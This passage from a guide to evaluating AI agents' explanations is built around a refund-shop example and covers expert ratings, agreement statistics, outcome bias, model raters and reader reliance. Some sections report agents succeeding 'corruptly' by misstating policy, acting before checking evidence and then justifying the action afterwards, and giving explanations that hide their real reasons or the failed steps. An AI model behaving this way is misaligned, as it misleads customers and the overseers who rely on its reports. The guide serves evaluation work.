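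The rating for the action allows for a choice "as good" as the expert's because many problems have several good solutions. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) explains that operators of a power grid can reroute power, change production, limit consumption slightly or draw on batteries. If an expert would have rerouted power and the system used a battery, either action might have prevented the overload.

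### The protocol

After sampling decisions in the same way as for the reruns, the shop takes these steps with each expert:

1. It shows the expert the stored observation and the policy then in force. The expert decides the case and writes down the reasons.
2. It shows the agent's action, and the expert rates it.
3. It shows the explanation, and the expert rates the reasons and whether they support the action.
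4. It lets the expert answer "can't tell" to any question and say what information is missing.

The experts work alone, and they don't know who or what wrote the explanation or what happened afterwards.

When the experts decide first, the agent can't influence their answer. If most of the experts' written reasons mention the fault shown in the photo, the shop also has good grounds for adding the condition of the goods to its reference list for completeness.

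Experts who decide before they read the explanation can't anchor on it, but they may become attached to their own answer and mark down a good alternative. Marot and colleagues list *anchoring*, an excessive reliance on the first piece of information a person sees, among the biases that affect operators. The shop can measure the effect of deciding first by having a randomly chosen group rate some explanations without doing so. If that group is much more lenient, either bias could be the cause, and the shop should look at the cases where the ratings diverge.

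To hide the source from the experts, the shop can mix the agent's explanations with ones that employees wrote for similar cases, edited to the same length and format. The employees' explanations also provide a benchmark, since an average rating of 1.6 for the agent is hard to interpret without knowing whether employees average 1.5 or 1.9. At the end, each expert can guess which explanations came from the agent. If the guesses are much better than chance, the source was not well hidden.

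Agreement can be measured without every expert rating every case. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied fraud analysts who saw transaction data alone, then a model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. They measured agreement at each stage on the subset of cases that the analysts shared, and expected the extra information to reduce differences between analysts. Experts who have all read the same explanation may agree because it persuaded them, which is a reason to measure agreement on their unaided decisions as well.

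Agreement can also depend on which experts take part. When Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited sleep specialists for *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, many declined, mainly because they feared being replaced by AI or giving away expert knowledge. Eight took part, and seven of them later said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. The specialists who declined might well have been less favourable. A shop should record how many experts it asked and why the others declined.

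### Hiding the outcome

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by how it was made. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments with undergraduates. The students read about medical decisions or gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and about the results. In one case, a physician operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, although 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The man recovered in one version and died in another.

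The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. Those the researchers asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings, so a written instruction to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

In the refund case, an expert who knows that the shop reversed the refusal will probably look harder for faults in the explanation, whatever the shop's reason for the reversal. But knowing the outcome can also help experts notice facts that everyone missed, so the shop may reveal it after they have finished and invite a second rating. It should keep the first rating unchanged and use it to measure agreement.

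### The same ratings can score 0.44 or 0.88

Suppose two experts rate 100 explanations on whether the stated reasons support the action, and the shop counts a rating of 2 as acceptance and anything lower as rejection. The experts agree on 90, accepting 85 and rejecting 5. Of the remaining 10, five are accepted only by the first expert and five only by the second.

*Raw agreement* is the share of explanations on which they agree, here 90/100, or 0.90. The correction for chance is:

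corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The common measures differ in how they estimate chance.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts observed agreement for the agreement expected if each expert kept the same acceptance rate but accepted explanations at random. Both experts accept 90 percent, so by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 of the explanations and both reject 0.1 × 0.1, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

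*Gwet's AC1* takes the average acceptance rate *p* and estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no question as 2*p*(1 − *p*). Here that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, which gives an AC1 of (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.88. The idea behind the formula is that raters guess only on cases they find hard. If nearly all the answers are the same, most cases were probably easy, so little of the agreement came from guessing. *PrivDev* (2026), which uses both kinds of measure, describes AC1 as far less sensitive to skewed ratings.

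Both numbers are correct. Kappa is low because the experts had few bad explanations to recognise and agreed on them only half the time. AC1 is high because they seldom disagreed overall. A shop can use raw agreement and AC1 to judge how often a second opinion would change a verdict. To find out whether the experts can reliably pick out bad explanations, it needs a figure for the rejections alone.

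That figure is the *specific agreement* on rejections: twice the number of explanations that both experts reject, divided by all the rejections they give. Each expert gives 10 rejections, so it is (2 × 5)/20, or 0.50. The next table compares the example with two other pairs of experts who have the same raw agreement:

| Ratings of 100 explanations | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on rejections |
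|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept 85, both reject 5, split on 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Both accept 45, both reject 45, split on 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| One accepts all 100, the other rejects 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

Kappa and AC1 are the same when acceptances and rejections are equally common. Reporting AC1 alone is risky because an expert who approves everything without reading it, as in the last row, gets a slightly higher AC1 than the careful pair in the first row.

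Kappa is also imprecise here, with a rough 95 percent interval from about 0.12 to 0.77, because it depends heavily on a handful of rejections. Adding more explanations that the experts are likely to reject would narrow the interval, but kappa would then describe agreement on the altered sample and not on the shop's usual decisions.

Real ratings show the same gap between kappa and AC1. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to one question, labelled "Complete", in only 11.8 percent of cases. Kappa for the yes-or-no answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

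### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa handles two raters who both judge every case. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters and any kind of scale, even when some ratings are missing, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. It suits a shop with five experts who each rate a different part of the sample. In the study reported in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), the researchers had planned to use Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. They switched to alpha and AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, because only four of their graders marked each assignment and the grades had a natural order.

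Alpha compares disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

*RedactionBench* (2026) gives the formula for two categories. In the example, the experts disagree on 10 of 100 explanations, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Of their 200 ratings, 180 are acceptances and 20 are rejections. Two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20/(200 × 199), or about 0.18. Alpha is therefore about 0.45, nearly the same as kappa, and it is just as sensitive to skewed ratings.

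On an ordered scale, a small disagreement should count less than a large one. *PrivDev* uses AC2 with partial credit of 1 − (*d*/*r*)², where *d* is the difference between two ratings and *r* is the range of the scale. On the 0-to-2 scale above, ratings one point apart get 0.75 credit and ratings two points apart get none.

By convention, an alpha above 0.667 allows tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong claims, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). These thresholds are hard to apply when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), language models rated 30 published software agents on 40 capabilities from 0 to 3. For the capability "Runnable" (someone else can run the agent), 74 of the 80 ratings were 2, yet alpha was only 0.50, below the 0.667 threshold.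 No agent's final rating was low enough to fail the requirement, so the disagreements made no practical difference.

Two other capabilities had low alphas because the raters could not agree on which agents fell short. For one of them, whether an agent reports its failures, alpha was 0.22 and the specific agreement that an agent fell short was 0.25. Agreement on the rare answer is therefore worth checking before blaming a low alpha on the skew.

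"Can't tell" answers also need care, because alpha normally treats them as missing. Naik and colleagues had two panels rate 22 of the agents using different selections of files. Where both panels gave a rating, alpha was 0.81, but the overall grades matched for only 11 of the 22 agents, no better than chance. Much of the disagreement was about which capabilities a panel felt able to rate. When the researchers counted "unassessed" as a separate answer, alpha fell to 0.63. A similar disagreement would arise in the refund shop if one expert rejected an explanation and another couldn't tell because the photo was blurred.

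Averaging over several experts gives steadier results than relying on one. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grades was 0.571. The panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.802, measured by an *intraclass correlation* (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items). A shop gets this added reliability only if it reports the panel's average and doesn't quote single ratings as expert opinion.

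### When the experts disagree with one another

Expert disagreement limits the score an agent can reach. Suppose two experts decide 100 refund cases unaided and differ on 10. The agent can match only one of them on each of those 10, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed (90 + 5)/100, or 0.95. The experts' agreement with each other is 0.90, so an agent that scores 0.91 matches them about as well as they match each other. The shop should report the agent's score beside the 0.90 and 0.95 figures.

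The shop should also examine why experts split on a case. If they disagree about whether the photo shows a crack, a sharper photo may settle it. If they agree that it shows wear but disagree about whether wear counts as a fault, the policy is unclear, and improving the agent won't raise agreement until someone rewrites the policy. Experts can discuss split cases after rating them, but the shop should still calculate agreement from the original ratings, since experts can reach consensus in a discussion simply because one of them is more senior.

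The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues shows how much can depend on whose judgement serves as the standard. The eight specialists marked *arousals*, brief disruptions of sleep, in recordings of brain activity and other signals. They first worked alone and then revised their marks after seeing an AI system's suggestions, with or without explanations. The researchers compared the marks with two standards for the same two recordings:

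- The *training standard* came from routine clinical work, in which one specialist had marked each recording. The AI had learned from annotations of this kind.
- The *consensus* combined the unaided marks of all eight participants with the training standard, giving more weight to the more reliable scorers.

The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one figure.

| | Training standard | Expert consensus |
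|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Specialists with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Evidence that assistance changed the score | p = 0.012 | p = 0.92 |

The AI clearly improved the specialists' scores against the training standard but made no difference to their scores against the consensus. This seems to come from the number of arousals they marked, which rose from an average of 108 when they worked alone to 154 with the AI. The increase brought them close to the 160 arousals in the training standard but further from the 76 in the consensus. Measured against the consensus, their recall improved but their precision fell. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, judged by the consensus, the specialists could not reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones.

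The consensus may also favour the participants' unaided work, because it includes their own unaided marks. The specialists agreed very little: Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, and on the same recordings one specialist marked 212 arousals and another 48. That alpha covers only events that scorers marked, so it leaves out the long stretches where everyone agreed that nothing had happened. Even so, the specialists differed so much that saying "the system agrees with experts" means little without naming the experts.

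Kraft and colleagues chose the training standard for their main tests in advance, so they could not pick the more favorable result afterwards. But they also describe the consensus as more suitable for claims about correctness, which seems right. If a refund agent has learned from one manager's past decisions, its agreement with that manager mostly shows that it imitates well. The shop should measure agreement with experts whose decisions were not used in training.

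### Examples from medicine and control rooms

Medical educators can score written reasoning with the R-IDEA scale, which gives a physician's notes up to 10 points for an interpretive summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an account of the alternatives. Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues used it in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). GPT-4, 21 senior physicians and 18 residents worked through cases in four stages and wrote up their reasoning at each. The median score was 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the senior physicians and 8 for the residents.

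The researchers counted incorrect reasoning separately. It appeared in 13.8 percent of GPT-4's answers, 12.5 percent of the senior physicians' and 2.8 percent of the residents'. The residents had the lowest scores for documentation but the fewest errors, so a rubric of this kind needs a separate rating for truth, like the one in the refund table.

Newer models score near the top of the scale. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues report in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4. If two systems both score 10 almost every time, the scale can't show which one reasons better. The refund rubric would have the same problem if the agent learned to mention every rule. The shop would then need harder cases or stricter descriptions of the top rating.

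AI4REALNET, a European research project, covers power grids, railways and air traffic control, where operators make many linked decisions. Its *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research website, describes an evaluation framework of 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The scenarios run in simulated environments, where other programs imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The indicators for people cover trust, usability, workload and how well operators and the AI work together. The evaluation takes place in two validation campaigns, according to the project's *Evaluation and test protocols*.

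Simulation makes expert ratings more practical because it can repeat exactly the same emergency, which never happens in a real control room. A simulator can present one failure to 10 operators without the AI's recommendation, then to 10 others with it. Evaluators can also pause the simulation before the result appears, which keeps outcome bias out of their ratings. Trust and workload are worth measuring, but they describe the operator's experience. A railway operator may trust a recommendation and find it easy to use while disagreeing with the reason on the screen. To score explanations, this design also needs the three questions about the action, the reasons and the support.

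### Using a language model as a rater

Experts are expensive, so the shop may want a language model to apply the rubric to thousands of explanations. The shop must first check whether the model's ratings are stable, and then whether they match the experts'.

The shop can easily test stability by submitting the same explanation several times. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models repeatedly rate recordings of call-centre conversations on 213 measures. Only 31 met their criteria for reliability. Some others gave unstable scores for single conversations but steady averages. With a rater like that, the shop could compare the average quality of two versions of its agent, but it couldn't use the rating of one customer's explanation to decide an appeal.

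The model must also receive the same material every time. Naik and colleagues had a second panel of model raters judge the same files, and 27 of 30 overall grades stayed the same, compared with 11 of 22 when the files changed. If the shop sends the photo to its experts but only a text summary to the model, any disagreement may come from the difference in evidence.

The shop needs to compare the model with the experts on a sample it hasn't used to write the model's instructions. Overall agreement is a poor guide when bad explanations are rare. Suppose the experts reject 10 of 100 explanations. A model that accepts everything agrees with them 90 percent of the time and finds none of the bad ones. Another model rejects 8 of the 10 bad explanations but also 12 of the 90 good ones. It agrees only 86 percent of the time but is far more useful for screening, because a person could review its 20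 rejections and find 8 of the 10 bad explanations.

Next, the shop compares the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. It removes one expert from the panel and measures how well that person's ratings match the others'. Then it puts the model in that expert's place and measures again, repeating this for each expert. If the model matches the remaining experts about as well as the removed expert did, it is a reasonable substitute for an expert in routine ratings. It should pass this test on each of the three questions.

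Naik and colleagues cite research in which models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other on some annotation tasks, and much less on others. They also cite a finding that models asked to choose the better of two answers often changed their choice when the order changed. The shop should check that ratings stay the same when it reverses the order of two answers, shortens an explanation without removing any reasons, or rewrites it in a more confident tone.

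Using more models as raters doesn't necessarily help. All the raters in *AgentStripes* came from one model family and worked from one prompt, and Naik and colleagues warn that the raters' agreement makes them look more independent than they are. Their software confirmed that 99 percent of the quotations the raters gave as evidence exist in the files, but the researchers have not measured whether the quotations support the ratings.

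Approval of a model rater applies only to the version and kind of case tested. The shop should keep sending a random sample to experts and repeat the comparison whenever the model, the rubric or the refund policy changes.

### Why agreement cannot establish faithfulness

Two refund agents might refuse the same request for different reasons, one because it is late and the other because of the earlier refunds. Both write "The request came after the 30-day window." The experts see identical observations, actions and explanations, so they have no basis for rating the two agents differently, even though only one explanation is faithful. More experts, better rubrics and perfect agreement would not help, because the difference lies in what each agent would have done with a different observation. Agreement therefore measures how plausible an explanation is to well-informed judges.

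In the refund case, an explanation that named the earlier refunds as the main reason would have been more faithful but would have scored lower on agreement, because the experts would have given it 0 for support. An agent that learned to please the experts would stop mentioning the refunds, but it could still count them against customers.

Experts can still show that some explanations are wrong, such as one that cites a purchase date that isn't in the record. Their objections also suggest what to test next. If an expert asks why the agent ignored a visible crack, the shop can rerun the case with a photo of an undamaged item and see whether the agent's decision changes.

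## Checking explanations against outcomes and readers' decisions

The shop eventually learns how some of its decisions turned out, and it may be tempted to treat the outcome as a verdict on the reason. But a bad reason can precede a good outcome, and a good reason can precede a bad one. In this section, a reason is *sound* if it is true on the information available and enough to support the action under the policy. (Kulesza and colleagues used the word for truth about the system.)

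| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reason | The agent refuses a late request for an undamaged item because it is late, and the customer accepts this | The agent approves a refund because a photo shows a crack, and the photo turns out to be fake |
| Unsound reason | The agent refuses a late request for an undamaged item because of earlier refunds, and the refusal stands | The agent refuses a late request for a faulty item because it is late, and the shop reverses the refusal |

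The refund record belongs in the bottom right corner. The reason for the refusal would have been just as unsound if the customer hadn't appealed and the refusal had stood.

A single success is weak evidence that the agent's reason was sound, because most decisions succeed either way. Suppose half of the agent's reasons are sound, and its decisions stand 90 percent of the time when the reason is sound and 80 percent when it isn't. Learning that a decision stood raises the chance that its reason was sound from 50 to only 53 percent. A reversal is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 33 percent. This weakness is separate from the outcome bias of human raters and would remain without them.

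### How often agents succeed improperly

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents get the right result in the wrong way. They ran three agents four times on each task in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a retailer or an airline in which another language model plays the customer. They added six requirements to the benchmark's own test of success: the agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They call a success that breaks any of these requirements a "corrupt success".

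| Agent and task | Succeeded | Succeeded and met all six requirements | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the usual measure but lower when the requirements were included. Many of the violations concerned what the agents told customers. In the corrupt airline runs, false statements about the policy made up 26 to 48 percent of the violations, depending on the agent. An agent can therefore give a customer the right refund while also telling them about a rule that doesn't exist.

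GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the agents, so its judgments of its own runs may have been too lenient. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. But GPT-5 had already flagged all of these cases, so the check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. Under the requirements, a misstated rule also counts as much as a forbidden payment, so the rates don't measure how many customers were harmed.

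Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents had the facts to justify an action before they took it. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, contains 656 cases from six areas, including customer service, healthcare and finance. A program records the facts each agent has established and what each fact is about. If an agent reads that one charge was for $49.99, it hasn't established the amount of a second charge, even if the two amounts are the same.

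Lin and colleagues ran five models, each with two sets of supporting software, three times on every case. The ten combinations fully succeeded in 37.7 to 67.2 percent of runs. On cases that called for a single action, agents that attempted an action did so before completing the required checks 37 to 67 percent of the time. These rates include runs where the action was wrong, so they aren't comparable with the rates of corrupt success. When agents completed the checks first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93 percent of the time.

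In another test, the researchers hid one decisive record in each of 43 cases. The three combinations they tested acted less often than before, but still acted in about half of the runs.

Given all the evidence in 100 cases, three combinations judged a proposed action correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time. When they had to find the evidence and take the action themselves in the same cases, they succeeded 28 to 52 percent of the time. An agent might therefore act without the evidence and later write a good justification from the complete file. The shop can detect this by comparing the time each fact entered the observation with the time of the action.

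Such a ledger shows what an agent could have used, but finding out what it did use still takes reruns.

A good result can also follow failed steps. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' tool calls one by one to find the first that could not validly run. An agent based on GPT-5.4 that followed an unchecked plan got the right result in 94 percent of 200 tasks, but only 47 percent of its runs had no invalid calls, so at least half of its successful runs included an invalid call. When a verifier checked the plan before the agent started, 94 percent of runs had no invalid calls. An invalid call may do no harm if the agent recovers from it, but an explanation that describes only the final, successful attempt misrepresents how the agent reached the result.

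### Separating completeness from difficulty

Outcomes are more informative across many decisions than for a single decision. Suppose the shop takes a random sample of 200 refund decisions and marks each explanation as complete or incomplete against its policy list. It then finds that it later reversed 5 percent of the decisions with complete explanations and 20 percent of those with incomplete ones. A manager might conclude that making explanations more complete would prevent most reversals.

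| Cases | Reversed, complete explanation | Reversed, incomplete explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 120 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 15 points |
| Easy | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 points |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 5 points |

Most of the gap disappears when the shop compares easy cases with easy ones and hard cases with hard ones. Hard cases involve more rules, so the agent is more likely to leave one out of the explanation, and it is also more likely to decide wrongly. Difficulty is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that affects both things being compared and can make them appear linked. Hard cases produced 17 percent of the complete explanations and 75 percent of the incomplete ones.

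To get one adjusted figure, the shop can weight the easy and hard rates by their shares of the whole sample, 60 and 40 percent:

complete: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

incomplete: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13.0%

Adjusting for difficulty reduces the gap from 15 points to 3.8, so difficulty accounts for about three quarters of it. The rough 95 percent interval for the adjusted gap runs from −6 to 14 points, so after this adjustment, completeness may be unrelated to reversals or fairly strongly related to them.

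The shop should judge each case's difficulty from the observation alone, for instance by counting the rules that apply. If employees rate difficulty after learning which decisions the shop reversed, they will tend to call those cases hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide real differences. The shop also shouldn't adjust for anything the explanation can influence, such as whether the customer appealed, because that could remove part of the effect it wants to measure.

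Difficulty is a better warning sign of reversal here than an incomplete explanation, though an incomplete explanation could still be useful even if it doesn't cause reversals. The shop reversed 24 percent of the hard decisions and 2.5 percent of the easy ones, a wider gap than the one between decisions with incomplete and complete explanations. If the shop can review only 80 decisions, it should review the hard ones.

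To test whether fuller explanations improve decisions, the shop could randomly choose half of the cases and require the agent to address every item on the policy list before deciding them. Random choice would also balance confounders that nobody has thought to record.

### Outcomes that appear only after some actions

The sample counts a decision as "not reversed" even if the customer never appealed. Suppose the agent refuses 100 requests, 20 customers appeal, and the shop reverses 10 of those refusals. At least 10 of the 100 refusals were wrong. If all 80 customers who didn't appeal also deserved a refund, 90 were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because customers who appeal probably differ from those who don't.

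The remedy is to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If a reviewer examines 20 of them and finds 2 wrong, the best estimate is that 10 percent of all the unappealed refusals are wrong, or 8 of the 80. That brings the estimated total to 18 wrong refusals out of 100, with a rough range from 11 to 35. Wrong approvals need the same kind of review, because customers rarely report a refund they weren't entitled to.

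*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a medical example of the same problem, in which a physician must decide whether to perform a biopsy. Nobody learns whether the patient has the disease unless the physician performs it. The paper gives every decision against a biopsy the same fixed value, which makes it possible to calculate a score but treats sending a sick patient home as no worse than sending a healthy one home.

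Explanations make the problem worse because they can affect who appeals. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 customers. A short explanation would lead 10 of them to appeal, while a fuller one that mentions the exemption for faulty goods would lead 40. If every appeal succeeds, the fuller explanation results in four times as many reversals, even though the decisions were identical and more customers got their money back. A manager who rewarded low reversal rates would encourage explanations that conceal the grounds for an appeal.

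Comparing recent decisions with older ones can also mislead. The refund record's outcome arrived after 12 days, so last week's decisions will seem more successful than last month's because fewer of their appeals have finished. The shop should compare outcomes at the same time after each decision, such as 30 days.

### Estimating what another action would have led to

Some explanations include claims about the action the agent rejected. For example, the agent might write, "I refuse late requests because most of these customers' items aren't faulty." The shop can inspect an item only after it approves a refund and the customer sends the item back, so it can't test this claim directly on the refused requests.

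If the agent sometimes approves such requests, the probabilities in the decision record make an estimate possible. Suppose 100 late requests came with clear photos and 100 with blurred ones. The agent approved each request with probability 0.5 if the photo was clear and 0.1 if it was blurred.

| Photo | Requests | Approved | Faulty on inspection | Weight of each approval | Estimated faulty items |
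|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 50 | 45 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 90 |
| Blurred | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 50 | | 140 |

Among the approved items, 50 of 60 were faulty, or 83 percent. This overstates the rate for all late requests, because the agent mostly approved those with clear photos. Weighting each approval by 1 divided by its probability of being approved corrects for this, because each approval then also represents similar requests that the agent happened to refuse. The estimate is then 140 of 200, or 70 percent, which contradicts the agent's claim that most of the items aren't faulty.

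The same method estimates how a different version of the agent would have performed on the old cases. For each recorded decision, the shop divides the probability that the new version would take the recorded action by the probability that the old version would, and multiplies the result by the outcome:

estimated average outcome = (1/*n*) × sum of [(new probability / old probability) × outcome]

A new version that approves every late request has a new probability of 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal, which gives the weights in the table. Refusals have a weight of 0, so their unknown outcomes don't matter.

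Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. Each approval with a blurred photo counts as ten requests, so one fewer faulty item in that group would have lowered the estimate from 70 to 65 percent. The problem grows when a decision takes several steps, because the probabilities multiply. Four steps with a probability of 0.5 each give a weight of 16.

The recorded probability must also be the probability of the action that reached the customer. If the model approves with a probability of 0.5 but the shop's software then blocks half of its approvals, the recorded probability should be 0.25. The record must contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If employees quietly approved requests from customers they knew to be honest, the approved items would be faulty more often than the refused ones, and no weighting based on the agent's probabilities would correct for that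 difference.

Weighting can't help with actions the agent never took. If the software blocked every approval after day 60, the probability of approval was zero, and there are no approved requests to represent the refused ones. The shop could extend the trend from earlier days, but it would be guessing about customers it has no evidence on. To learn more, it has to try the action, perhaps by approving a small random share of cheap orders after day 60 and inspecting the items. Until then, it should limit its estimate to requests that had a real chance of approval.

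### Following the system when it is right

An explanation can also affect the outcome by changing what its readers do. Suppose employees review the agent's decisions before they reach customers. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The shop can measure it with two rates:

- the share of the system's right decisions that readers follow
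- the share of its wrong decisions that readers overrule

Suppose three groups of employees each review the same 100 decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| Explanation shown | Right decisions followed | Wrong decisions overruled | Agreement with the agent | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76% | 72% |
| Persuasive | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 92% | 80% |
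| Informative | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76% | 88% |

The persuasive explanation scores highest on raw agreement, although it halved the number of errors that employees caught. The informative explanation scores the same as no explanation, because employees followed more right decisions and overruled more wrong ones, which left their total agreement unchanged.

Even the share of correct final decisions can be misleading. The persuasive explanation raises it from 72 to 80 percent, but employees would also reach 80 percent by approving everything unread. If the agent got worse and only half of its decisions were right, employees who followed and overruled it at the same rates as before would be correct 57.5 percent of the time with the persuasive explanation, 60 percent with none and 85 percent with the informative one. The shop should therefore report how often employees follow right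 decisions and how often they overrule wrong ones. If it needs a single figure, it should weight the two rates by the cost of each kind of error.

These rates still count employees as following the agent when they would have made the same decision alone. To isolate the agent's influence, the shop can ask employees to decide first, then show them the agent's decision and explanation. Among cases where the two decisions differed, the shop counts how many employees switched to the agent's decision when it was right, and how many kept their own correct decision when the agent was wrong. As with the experts, the shop should also keep a group that doesn't decide first.

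All of this requires knowing which decisions were right. If the shop judges decisions by appeals, it will count many wrong refusals as right, and employees who overrule those refusals will appear to rely on the agent too little.

### What trust ratings measure

Researchers more often ask people how much they trust a system. A trust scale usually has several statements, such as "I trust the autonomous system", which people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Winikoff (2026) used such scales in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* to compare full explanations with *contrastive* ones, which cover only why a system did one thing instead of another.

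Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They received no explanations, full explanations or contrastive explanations. Of 161 responses, Winikoff analysed 104. The table gives the median trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
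| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |

The paper lists the medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust.

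Participants' preferences followed a different pattern. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which participants may have wanted to know. Contrastive explanations may work best when the reader chooses which alternative to compare against.

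The scales also have problems. Winikoff measured trust in each system with both a single question and a longer scale, and excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks because their two answers differed too much. If about a fifth of attentive people report their trust inconsistently, researchers should be cautious about small differences between groups. People's general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38). One group may therefore start out more trusting than another, so researchers need to assign explanations at random or measure trust beforehand.

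Gyevnar and colleagues also studied trust, using explanations of self-driving cars' behavior that their simulation method generates. They report that the explanations increased participants' trust in autonomous vehicles, and that participants rated them at least as highly as explanations written by other people. When a study compares the same people's trust before and after they see explanations, some of the increase can come from watching a car drive well. A control group that sees the same scenes without explanations would separate the two effects.

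Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Winikoff describes the systems in the study that way, so more trust was the better response. But a study like this can't show whether an explanation would also make people trust a system that was wrong. Testing that requires some scenarios in which the system makes a mistake.

### Comparing what readers say with what they do

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, collected both ratings and predictions from eight experienced players of strategy games. Their method draws a diagram of how the numbers of different units in a game influence one another, for instance that having more barracks leads to more soldiers. The players rated the diagrams for individual moments of a game on a scale from 1 to 5:

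| Statement about the diagrams | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with them | 4.50 |
| They contained enough information | 4.38 |
| I am confident that the agents will act in accordance with them | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | 4.00 |
| They are consistent with the agents' strategies | 4.75 |

The players also predicted what would happen next in the game. They got 8 of 8 questions right with the diagrams and 4 of 8 with a more common kind of explanation, which scores each feature's importance. Each player answered questions with both kinds of explanation. If the answers were independent and the two kinds equally useful, a gap this large would arise about 8 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory.

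The predictions are still better evidence than the ratings, because they can be checked against right answers and compared across the two kinds of explanation. The players didn't rate the other kind of explanation on the same statements, so we can't tell whether a rating of 4.63 is high. They gave their highest rating to the statement that the diagrams match the agents' strategies, which they can't verify by looking at a diagram. One player found a pair of opposing arrows hard to understand until the experimenter explained that it showed a trade-off, so readers without that help might do worse.

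Explanations do less well in studies of decisions than in these ratings. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. The shop should therefore treat satisfaction and trust as evidence about readers' experience, and record separately whether readers followed the agent, overruled it or asked for more information.

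### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

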